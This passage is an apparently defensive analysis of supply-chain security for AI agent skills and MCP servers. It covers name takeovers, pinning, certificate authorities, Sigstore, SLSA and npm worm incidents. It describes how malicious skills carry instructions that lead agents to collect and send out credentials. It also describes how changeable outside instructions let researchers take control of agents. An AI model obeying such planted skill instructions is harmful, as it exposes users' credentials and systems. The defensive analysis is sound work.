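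The kit checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. It then uploaded the customer's model to the attacker's bucket, where the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. In Hadad's test, an automated program replaced the file in time, and the code in the replacement ran when the customer deployed the model. The attack worked only if the customer had no default bucket in that region yet. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0 of the kit, released on 15 April 2026.

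This case has the simplest remedy, which is to check the owner as well as the name. The customer's software already had a record of which project should own the bucket. Dana's software usually has no such record of who paperclerk is supposed to be, so fixing the problem in a public marketplace takes more work.

### Retired names, verified names and keys

None of the four remedies covers every case. The table assumes that Dana's software recorded the key or hash from genuine files before the attack.

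| Remedy | A stranger registers an old name | A lookalike name | A thief takes over the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire old names | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Verify the account or web domain | No effect if the stranger now controls it | Helps users who know the real name | No effect |
| Recognise the publisher by a key | Stops it | No help at first installation | Stops it if the thief lacks the key |
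| Recognise the files by their hash | Stops it | No help at first installation | Stops changes to the recorded version |

GitHub retires some repositories' names, so that nobody can register them again after their owners leave, but only once the repositories' downloads have passed a threshold. This protects the most popular projects, where a takeover would do the most damage, and leaves other names available for reuse. It evidently didn't protect the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found.

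If every name were retired, a developer who deleted an account by mistake might lose the name for good, and desirable names would slowly run out. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for names that other people's software requests automatically. A milder option would use the permanent number that GitHub gives each account, which a new holder of the name does not inherit. A marketplace could store that number with each listing and stop serving the skill if the number changed.

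Alternatively, a marketplace can host the files itself, as ClawHub does. Downloads then don't depend on old GitHub addresses, so a change of ownership there can't alter them. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended self-hosting to the marketplaces they contacted. Users can still download a malicious skill if the marketplace hosts one.

Verification ties a name to something outside the registry. The official MCP Registry, a directory that the protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025, builds this into its names. If paperclerk published an MCP server there, its name would begin with io.github.paperclerk, and the registry would accept it only from someone logged in to GitHub as paperclerk. A company that owns example.com can publish under com.example by placing a public key in the domain's DNS records (the public settings that direct traffic to a domain) or in a file on its website,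 then signing a message with the matching private key.

The registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code, so it also has to connect each description to the right files. For a package on npm or PyPI, it checks that the package contains the server's registry name. This prevents a stranger from presenting someone else's package as their own.

These checks would prevent a stranger from publishing under Naveenkm07's name, but the account Naveenkm007 could still publish under its own name. The registry doesn't establish who is behind an account or whether they mean well, and it leaves code scanning to the package registries and to other directories that reuse its entries. Someone who registers an abandoned GitHub name, buys a lapsed domain or steals the owner's login can pass the same check as the original owner.

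Verified domains are most useful for companies people already know. One FakeGit repository, 45d5r/databricks-mcp-server, posed as a connector for the data company Databricks. A user who knows the company's website is databricks.com could look for com.databricks at the start of the name and reject anything else. This check works only if the user makes it and the company has published a server under that domain. It doesn't help with paperclerk, who has no famous domain and whose verified name is as unfamiliar to Dana as the unverified one was.

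A domain is also a name that somebody has to keep control of. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found placeholder addresses, the kind people put in examples, leading to scam sites. The addresses appeared in 349 agent skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. The people who used them probably thought of them as filler, but an address that anyone can register may eventually lead to a real site.

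A key identifies a publisher without relying on the name. If Dana's software had stored paperclerk's public key, a stranger who later registered the name could not have signed an update that her software would accept. A key could also have limited the damage in the 20 repositories that TrojanPony broke into. The thief had an access token, but if users' software had also required the developer's signature, the token alone would not have been enough to get a tampered version accepted. Requiring a signature would not stop a lookalike, because its publisher can sign it with their own key.

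A hash identifies the files themselves, regardless of who published them. For models, Saraf and Balassiano recommend using a fixed commit, which is a recorded state of a repository with its own hash. They also suggest copying important models to storage the user controls and searching code for references to names that a stranger could register. A fixed hash protects Dana from a new owner's files if her agent compares it with the files it receives. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reports that four major coding agents could install a swapped plugin despite a fixed hash. Even when the comparison works, a hash identifies only one version, so Dana will need a new hash as soon as paperclerk fixes a bug.

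## Is it enough to approve a component once?

Dana approved pdf-forms once, when she installed it, and her agent has loaded it ever since. This is a loose form of trust on first use. The best-known example is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers.

Every SSH server has a key pair. At the first connection, the server sends its public key and signs some data from the session to show that it holds the private key. The user's program has no earlier key to compare, so it displays a fingerprint, a short hash of the public key, and asks whether to continue. If the user types "yes", the program stores the key beside the server's name. At each later connection, the program compares the key it receives with the stored one and connects without asking if they match. If they differ, it warns that someone may be intercepting the connection and normally refuses to log in until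 the user deletes the old key.

As long as the user respects that refusal, the only guarantee is that every later connection to that name reaches someone who holds the same private key as at first contact. This requires no outside authority, and it defeats an attacker who first appears after that contact.

An attacker who intercepts the first connection gets past this check, because the program stores the attacker's key. But the attacker has to keep intercepting connections to avoid detection. The first time the user reaches the real server, its key won't match the stored one and the program will warn the user.

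The other gap is that keys change for legitimate reasons, such as a reinstalled server, and the program can't tell these changes from an attack. In March 2023 GitHub replaced one of the keys that identified its servers over SSH, because the private half had briefly appeared in a public repository. Users who had stored the old key got the full warning when they connected to the real GitHub, although anyone who had copied the leaked key could have impersonated GitHub to them without triggering it.

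The first gap is wider for agent skills than for SSH. An SSH attacker has to be on the network path at the right moment, while someone who publishes a malicious skill can wait for Dana to find it. If paperclerk was malicious from the start, no legitimate pdf-forms will appear later to trigger a warning.

### Do people check fingerprints or heed warnings?

SSH relies on users to close both gaps by hand, but most don't, as Peter Gutmann concluded in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011). The check can be automated if a server's owner publishes the key's fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, but few owners do. Neef and Wisiol scanned more than 500 million names for *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022) and found that only about 1 domain in 10,000 had such a record. More than half of those records lacked the signatures that protect DNS data from tampering.

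People who try to compare fingerprints make mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand and colleagues had 1,047 participants compare fingerprints in six formats. Participants were more likely to mistake a near match for an exact one with the usual string of hexadecimal digits than with the other formats, and they did best with ordinary sentences. Those participants knew that their task was to compare fingerprints. In *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder and colleagues simulated an attack on 28 participants using the messaging app Signal, and most failed to compare keys correctly.

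The evidence on warnings is more mixed. Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million browser security warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33% of Firefox's, so the design of a warning probably matters a lot. The study didn't cover SSH warnings, which mostly reach technical users, but those users have their own reason to ignore them. If maintenance causes 999 of every 1,000 key changes, someone who always deletes the old key and continues will be right 999 times.

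### Android's signing keys and the web's pins

Android applies trust on first use to apps without asking the user anything. Each developer signs an app with their own key, which no authority has to approve. Once the app is on a phone, Android accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key, so a stranger who copies the app's name can't replace the installed version.

For years, a developer who lost the key had to publish a new app and ask every user to switch. Android 9 eased this in 2018 by letting developers use an old key to sign a statement identifying its replacement. Google also offers to store developers' keys, which prevents many losses but makes Google a central authority for those apps.

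Android's check that an update is signed with the same key doesn't protect users if the developer turns malicious or sells the app. In late 2020, an update turned Barcode Scanner, an app with more than 10 million installations, into malware. The security company Malwarebytes found that the same key had signed the clean and malicious versions, so the update passed Android's check as designed. The developer, LavaBird, blamed a buyer to whom it was transferring the app.

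A similar idea worked less well for websites. Under HTTP public key pinning, which became a standard in 2015, a site sent browsers a list of hashes of its public keys and told them how long to remember it. The browser then refused any connection that used none of those keys, even if a certificate authority had approved the certificate. The site had to list at least one backup key in case it lost the first.

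The internet monitoring company Netcraft found in March 2016 that fewer than 0.1% of certificates came with pins, and that about a third of the sites using pins had set them up incorrectly. Later that year *Smashing Magazine*, a site for web developers, locked out returning readers when its new certificate didn't match the pins stored in their browsers. The site had told browsers to keep those pins for a year and couldn't delete them remotely. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also have pinned their own keys and locked out its visitors. Chrome dropped the feature in January 2019 and Firefox a year later.

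Part of the difference is how often the remembered key or certificate changes. An Android developer can use one signing key for decades, while websites routinely replace their certificates and often their keys too. Android users also had a clumsy fallback, which was to delete an app and install its successor.

### What does the software remember?

For an agent component, the software could remember a name, a publisher's key or a hash of the files. The choice determines which later changes it can notice:

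| Later event | Remembers the name | Remembers the key | Remembers the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets the name or account, but not the key | Misses it | Notices | Notices |
| The publisher turns malicious, or sells the key with the project | Misses it | Misses it | Notices |
| A web page or library that the component uses changes | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The publisher fixes a bug | No prompt | No prompt | Prompts the user |

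Agent skills have the weakest version of one-time approval, which is tied to the skill's identity. Li and colleagues add that the framework does not notify users when installed content changes. SSH at least prints a warning when a server's key changes. If a thief takes over paperclerk's account, Dana's agent will follow the thief's instructions under the approval she gave to paperclerk.

Pinning a key would be a large improvement and wouldn't disrupt honest updates. Pinning a hash detects more changes, but it also raises an alarm at every bug fix, much as web pins did at every unplanned key change.

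### Harmless at first

A key would not have revealed the harmful change to postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a service companies use for receipts, password resets and other email. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled.

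The developer had copied the code from Postmark's own project and released it on npm under the same name, so anyone who thought Postmark had published the package was wrong from the start. The later change came from the same account, and any signature would have used the same key, so only the package's hash would have changed.

According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on the 17th, so the fifteen clean versions covered only about two days. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in real use. That figure is a guess, but the harm to any one organisation could have been serious because password resets pass through such a service.

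The cloned skills that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. According to TechRadar, the lookalikes on skills.sh did nothing malicious at first, but once they had a solid number of downloads, the attackers added instructions that made agents gather passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and send them out. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be holding for future attacks, and these packages would pass any inspection while they were empty.

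The 1.7 million installations of one family of these skills don't measure how many people the change reached, because they presumably include many copies of the harmless version. Installing a skill copies its files, so someone who installed that version would keep it until they updated or reinstalled. Li and colleagues include the campaign among their seven documented incidents. They class it under lookalike names, inflated rankings and copies that survive removal, but not under modification after installation. The two accounts are compatible if most victims installed the skills after the change. In that case, a stored hash would have protected only the people who installed them before it.

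The hosting platforms removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity, but the skill format has no way to recall copies already installed. A hash doesn't solve this, because it keeps the installed version in place whether that version is good or bad.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Pinning means fixing a component to one exact version by its hash. Marketplaces for coding agents use the 40-character hash of a commit. A reviewer reads the code at that commit, the marketplace lists the hash, and the agent should install only that code. Pinning is needed because a repository can be taken over after its skills are in use. AIR Security says that such takeovers, of the repositories behind 925 skills, affected 134,000 agents.

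Plugin4Shell, which the company published on 17 September 2026, is a flaw in the last step. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit, but none of them checked that they had received it. In some circumstances Git, the version-control software that fetches the files, gives a label chosen by the repository's owner priority over the commit. The agent could therefore install different code and still report the approved version. The fix is for the agent to compare the commit it received with the pinned one and stop if they differ.

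Only an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the flaw, but a pin is supposed to protect users even when a publisher's account is stolen or the publisher turns malicious. AIR Security found that with automatic updates on, the victim didn't have to click anything.

Marketplaces couldn't fully fix this, because the agent uses the hash to retrieve the files. They could accept only repositories on sites that forbid labels resembling a commit hash, but that would exclude other sites the agents support and wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, which failed in a slightly different way.

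AIR Security told all four vendors in June. Two have released fixes:

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the check, and AIR Security verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None announced | AIR Security reported no fix in September, and there is no public sign of one since |
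| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Copilot's status is the least certain. GitHub had only recently let users pin plugins to an exact commit in its command-line tool, in the pre-release that *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* describes. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes pre-releases up to 28 November, and the notes for versions 1.0.117 and 1.0.118 list several plugin repairs but no check of the pinned commit. This is only weak evidence that the flaw remains, since GitHub could have fixed it earlier or without mentioning it. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 also omit its fix.

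AIR Security has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and it announced that customers of both were safe from Plugin4Shell. But OpenAI's own list of changes also supports the central claim, since it includes the missing check. Users can't easily detect this kind of failure, because someone who had chosen a reviewed plugin and pinned it correctly would have seen a normal installation.

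### Approving each version

Li and colleagues propose version-bound trust, in which an approval applies only to files with a particular hash. When Dana approves pdf-forms, her agent would store the hash of the whole folder. Before loading the skill, it would compute the hash again and, if even one character had changed, ask her to approve the new version. Unlike pinning, which controls which version the agent fetches, this check would also catch a file that someone altered on her laptop. Version-bound trust would require changes to both the skills standard and the programs that run skills.

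The obvious drawback of approving every update is the number of prompts. If a company uses 200 components and each has one update a month, it must make 2,400 approvals a year, which takes 400 hours at ten minutes each. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, the company will receive a malicious one about once every four years. By then, whoever handles the prompts will have approved nearly 10,000 harmless updates and is unlikely to be reading the prompts closely. Li and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue, which they say undermined Android's early permission prompts.

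Their compromise is to ask again only when an update changes the skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. This would spare Dana a prompt for every corrected spelling mistake. But it requires measuring the change in behaviour, and the size of an edit is a poor guide, since the attack in postmark-mcp took only one line. Measuring the change is even harder when the instructions are in ordinary language, because Li and colleagues write that no existing tool can reliably predict what a skill's instructions will make an agent do. Until one can, the threshold will either let some attacks through or produce most of the prompts it was meant to avoid. They also suggest a simpler interim measure, which is to show users a summary of what changed before the skill next runs, so Dana might notice that a form-filling skill would now send email.

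Delaying updates also carries a risk. If Dana ignores a prompt, she keeps any security hole that the update would have closed. Security problems in skills seem to come from carelessness more often than malice, so refusing every update could easily make her less safe. Publishers could mark urgent fixes, but an attacker could use the same mark. A fixed waiting period before updates would delay repairs as well as attacks.

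Even a user who reads every change approves only the files in the skill's folder, not any outside instructions they refer to. Li and colleagues cite an AIR Security scan of 142,836 published skills, which found that 17,822, about one in eight, referred to outside instructions that could change. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times in total. AIR Security took control of more than 26,000 agents this way using its own test skill, whose files, and therefore hash, never changed.

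Software libraries carry the same risk. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that was harmless when reviewed but became dangerous after someone published a new release of a library it used. This is easy to prevent, because the author can list the libraries' exact versions and hashes in a file that the approval covers. An author can also copy a web page into the skill's folder, but that doesn't work for a skill that needs the current page, such as one that looks up this year's tax rules.

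With a remote MCP server, Dana's computer may have no program files to hash. Her agent could store a hash of the server's tool descriptions and ask her to approve the server again if they change, but the code runs on the publisher's machine and can change between calls. Users of postmark-mcp had a package they could have pinned. If the developer had offered the same tool as a remote server, it could have started copying their email without changing any file on their computers.

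## What does a certificate or signature prove?

Trust on first use leaves Dana's first contact with paperclerk unprotected, because her software has no earlier key to compare with the one it receives. The web fills that gap with central organisations called certificate authorities. A certificate is a statement, checked and signed by one of these authorities, that a particular public key belongs to a name such as example.com.

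For most certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It gives the applicant a random value to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records, then looks for it there. A criminal who has registered a lookalike domain can also pass this check.

When Dana opens her bank's website, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The bank's certificate is signed with an intermediate key, whose own certificate is signed with a certificate authority's root key. The browser follows these signatures until it reaches a root certificate already on Dana's computer. Only the company that installed the root certificate vouches for it, so the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities everyone else relies on.

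### Any authority can vouch for any name

Browsers come with more than a hundred root certificates, belonging to several dozen certificate authorities. With few exceptions, each authority can issue a certificate for any website, and browsers will accept it even if the site's owner has always used a different authority. A site whose owner chooses a careful authority is therefore still exposed to mistakes by the others. If 50 authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

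DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, had such a breach in 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the investigation done for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, including one that covered every Google subdomain. Someone used it to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

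DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. It had missed the Google certificate, which became public on 28 August after Chrome warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the few authorities whose certificates it would accept for Google's sites, a form of pinning. DigiNotar was not on the list, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted.

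The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. The logs were on the same machines and showed signs of tampering, so the investigators could not rule out further rogue certificates. An independent auditor had checked the company every year against a European standard, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

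### Why large authorities are slow to remove

DigiNotar was small enough to drop quickly, but Symantec was too large. SC Magazine put Symantec's share of the internet's valid certificates at more than 30% in 2015. In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list drew attention to a series of questionable Symantec certificates. That March, Google said the count of wrongly issued certificates had risen from an initial 127 to at least 30,000, in a statement quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Symantec called the larger figure exaggerated and maintained that the number was 127.

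The two sides were probably counting different things. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies there. If nobody supervised the checks, every certificate from those organisations was suspect, even if nobody could show that it was wrong.

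Chrome could not remove Symantec's roots all at once without blocking its users from a large part of the web. The plan Markham circulated in May (*Google Plan for Symantec posted*, 2017) would have ended trust in the older certificates by January 2018. Under the slower final schedule, Chrome began rejecting certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018. According to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), companies could postpone the change on their own computers until 1 January 2019, almost two years after the first public warning.

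Long-lived certificates made the delay worse. In the discussion Markham started, Kathleen Wilson wanted new certificates from Symantec's old system to last about 13 months, because three-year certificates would have kept that system in use until 2020.

Chrome removed Entrust more smoothly in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's reply, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), blamed a misreading of the industry's rules and described later errors as unrelated to security. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired and rejected only those issued after 11 November 2024, so websites had time to switch. This method suits a careless authority better than one controlled by an attacker.

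To apply that cut-off, Chrome needed the date Entrust had issued each certificate. An authority dates its own certificates and could backdate them, so Chrome used timestamps from public logs instead.

### What Certificate Transparency added

Those logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar breach. It works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several public logs.
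2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day.
3. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough timestamps from logs the browser recognises.
5. Domain owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

Anyone can add to such a log, but nobody can change its existing entries without being detected. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log. The operator signs this hash, and outsiders keep it. Changing or deleting an old entry would produce a different hash from the one they kept. To show that a certificate is one of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

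In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Symantec had issued without permission. Chrome then required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016, and extended the rule to every authority in 2018. The Symantec removal began with certificates from before June 2016 because wrongly issued certificates from after that date had "a reasonable chance of being detected", according to Google's plan.

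Certificate Transparency exposes wrongly issued certificates but doesn't stop them from being issued. A certificate can be logged without the domain owner's approval, and an attacker can use it at once. The owner still has to notice the entry, recognise it as wrong and get the certificate revoked.

Even specialists can miss a wrongly issued certificate. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. The first dated from February 2024. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had failed to flag them, and the company learned of them from outsiders. Fina said they were for internal tests. Microsoft had trusted Fina, but Chrome and Firefox never had. A small business that has never heard of these logs probably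 won't do better than Cloudflare at spotting such certificates.

### Malware with valid signatures

Authorities also issue certificates for signing programs. A code-signing certificate contains a company's name instead of a domain, and Windows shows that name when someone installs the program. Attackers can steal a software company's private key or persuade an authority to issue them a certificate under a false or borrowed identity. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, used keys that belonged to two Taiwanese hardware companies.

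*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examined 325 malicious Windows programs that carried signatures and found that 189 of the signatures were valid. The attackers had used 111 certificates, and authorities had revoked only 27 of them. The other 136 programs had broken signatures, typically copied from legitimate software, but some antivirus products still treated such files more leniently than unsigned ones. The sample included only signed malware, so it can't show what share of all malware is signed.

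Revocation is less effective for programs than for websites. A website can replace its certificate in minutes, but a program may stay in use for years after its certificate expires. Windows therefore accepts an old signature if a trusted timestamp shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. If the certificate authority later revokes the certificate, it has to choose a date from which signatures are invalid, and signatures made on malware before that date remain valid.

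An attacker may not need a certificate of their own, since TrojanPony loaded its malware through someone else's validly signed program. Honest developers, however, have to pay for a code-signing certificate and protect its private key for years. Few hobbyists get one, and paperclerk probably wouldn't either.

### Signing without a permanent key

Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, removes both obstacles. Its method is known as keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. Suppose paperclerk turns the script from pdf-forms into an npm package and publishes it through GitHub Actions, which runs build programs on GitHub's computers:

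1. GitHub gives the build job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow, the file of build instructions.
2. The job generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the repository and workflow.
4. The job signs the package's hash, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
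5. The job discards the private key.

Dana's software can later check the signature, follow the certificate back to Sigstore's root and confirm from the log that the job signed during those ten minutes. It must also check that the signature came from the expected repository. Otherwise, malware that an attacker signs from their own account will pass all the other checks.

Since July 2025, npm has offered a related system for uploads called trusted publishing. Developers used to store a long-lived publishing token, and anyone who copied it could use it. With trusted publishing, the developer tells npm which workflow may release the package, and that workflow gets a credential that expires within minutes. npm also generates an attestation automatically, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains.

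An attestation is a signed statement about a component. It usually lists the build service, the source repository, the exact commit, the build instructions and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust such a statement. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, which npm's attestations reach, a hosted service produces and signs the record, so an outsider can't forge it on their own computer. At level 3, the service must also keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key.

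### Dividing the keys

The Update Framework (TUF) starts from the assumption that someone will eventually break into the registry. It limits the damage by giving different keys different jobs:

| Role | What its key signs | What a thief with only this key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all roles | Replace every other key, so several people hold root keys offline |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Approve a malicious file, but not present it as current |
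| Snapshot | The current version of every list | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Hide new releases for a while |

TUF can also require several signatures for one role. Suppose five people each hold a root key, each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, and a change needs three signatures. The chance that thieves get enough keys is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. In practice the keys are only partly independent, since one flaw in a device that all five people use could expose every key.

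A registry can delegate part of TUF's targets role to paperclerk, so that only paperclerk's key can approve paperclerk's files. An intruder in the registry then can't replace pdf-forms. Someone who steals paperclerk's key can't approve files for other publishers' packages, but can approve a malicious pdf-forms, which TUF will deliver as a normal update.

### When someone steals the publisher's access

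The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread by stealing npm tokens from infected computers and using them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA put the total at more than 500 packages. npm adds its own signature to every package it distributes, including the infected ones.

Similar worms have since become common. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists several from 2026 that repeat the same cycle of stealing credentials and republishing. The packages hit by one of them, ChainDrop, together have over two billion installations a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). That figure measures the packages' popularity, not infections.

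In March 2026, attackers obtained the publishing token for LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many different language models, through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. They used the token to release versions that stole passwords and keys during installation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. Users who had pinned an older version were safe, but PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

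Trusted publishing would have helped, because the project would have had no long-lived token to leak. If LiteLLM had adopted it before the attack rather than after, users could also have noticed that the malicious versions lacked the usual attestation. In an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, the malicious releases did lack the attestations that came with normal ones, according to AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*. But a missing attestation is a useful clue only if someone's software checks for it.

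### Malicious releases with valid provenance

In several attacks in 2026, the malicious releases carried valid attestations. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers first ran code in one of the project's automated jobs and used it to plant files in a cache shared with the release job. When the release job ran, the planted code took the job's identity token from memory and published the packages. The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository and workflow, so a user who checked for the expected builder would have seen nothing wrong.

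Some reports described these attestations as level 3. The SLSA project disputes that because the build service had failed to isolate the jobs from one another, and it argues that a real level 3 service would have blocked the attack. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument seems right for this attack. Both jobs that published the malware ended with an error, so an alarm for packages released by failed jobs could have caught them within minutes.

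Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack also led to a ransom incident in the company's GitHub environment, but that the attackers did not reach customers' production systems.

Three weeks later, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, added malicious code to several repositories without review and let the normal workflows publish it. Isolation would not have helped, because the build service worked correctly and the attestations accurately described packages built from malicious source code. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total. In August an attacker released ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, again all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini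 Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

The next target was an agent component, the MCP server dforge-mcp on npm. On 9 September someone used its developer's account for 105 minutes. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attacker changed a few lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would produce a new release. The malicious version was the newest for about 36 minutes. It opened a hidden connection that let the attacker run commands, but only once someone started the server.

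CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The attacker needed no npm password because npm trusted the repository, which the attacker could change. CloudSEK found no evidence that any organisation had been successfully attacked through the package.

Even the link between a package and its repository was flawed, because npm initially recorded the trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent number that GitHub's tokens also contain. If a developer renamed or deleted a repository before publishing from it, a stranger could register the old name and release new versions of the package. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. In Bloom's test, a release published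 through the re-registered repository had a valid attestation.

Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw. In October GitHub began cancelling these arrangements if the developer doesn't publish within 48 hours. The first successful release now also ties the package to the repository's permanent number.

### Which safeguards would have worked?

The cases differ in where the attacker got in, so no one safeguard covers them all:

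| Safeguard | Stolen publishing token (LiteLLM) | Tampered build (TanStack) | Malicious source (Red Hat, dforge-mcp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Leaves no long-lived token to steal | No effect | No effect |
| Requiring an attestation from the usual workflow | Stops it, if the project normally has one | No effect | No effect |
| Isolated builds (SLSA level 3) | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
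| An independent rebuild from the same source | Reveals a difference | Reveals a difference | No effect |
| Proof that a second person reviewed the source | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the reviewer notices |

SLSA's newest version covers the last row with a separate track for source code, which records whether a project's review rules were active and who took part. These records would probably have exposed the Red Hat releases, which skipped review. They are less useful for pdf-forms, because paperclerk works alone and has no reviewer.

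A developer could also keep a signing key offline and approve each release by hand. An attacker who had only the GitHub account or token could then not publish, so this would cover all three columns. But it would end automatic releases, which are much of the appeal of GitHub Actions. It would fail if the developer signed a tampered release without noticing, or if the key were on an infected computer. CloudSEK suspects that the dforge-mcp attacker got in through an infected computer.

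If every check on a package succeeds, Dana knows which account or workflow signed it, and which source code and build service produced it. She doesn't know whether the account's owner was in control of it at the time of signing, or whether the code is harmless. The attestation still helps a reviewer, because it identifies the source code to read and connects that code to the package Dana installs. This matters for a package like dforge-mcp, where the malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file.

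A build attestation is less useful for a typical skill because there is nothing to build. A reviewer can read the same SKILL.md and scripts that the agent will load, and a hash is enough to show that these are the files that were reviewed. A signature would add evidence of who released them.

### Which agent systems support signing?

Support for signing depends mostly on how a component reaches the user. The Agent Skills standard requires neither signatures nor hashes. OpenClaw's marketplace didn't require signing either when Bhardwaj surveyed the field in February 2026 (*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, 2026). Developers can still sign a skill with Sigstore, but the agent won't look for the signature.

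MCP servers have better options, because many are ordinary npm or PyPI packages and can use the attestations those registries already offer. Docker builds and signs many of the servers in its own MCP catalogue, which makes it a central authority for them. MCPB, a bundle format for servers that run on the user's computer, has a command-line tool that can sign and verify bundles. MCP itself doesn't require signing, so in each case the publisher or the catalogue decides whether to do it.

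Other tools record hashes without signatures. MCPShield, for example, stores hashes of a user's MCP server configurations to detect later changes. Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, writes a similar file for skills. The file has space for signed attestations, but SkillFortify can't create them yet.

There seems to be no public count of how many skills or MCP servers carry a signature, and such a count would be a poor measure of how many users benefit. For instance, npm's install command doesn't reject a package for lacking an attestation, and users who want to check have to run a separate command. Few people will do that by hand. Bloom estimates from dozens of organisations' data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies.

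## Can a marketplace vet components for everyone?

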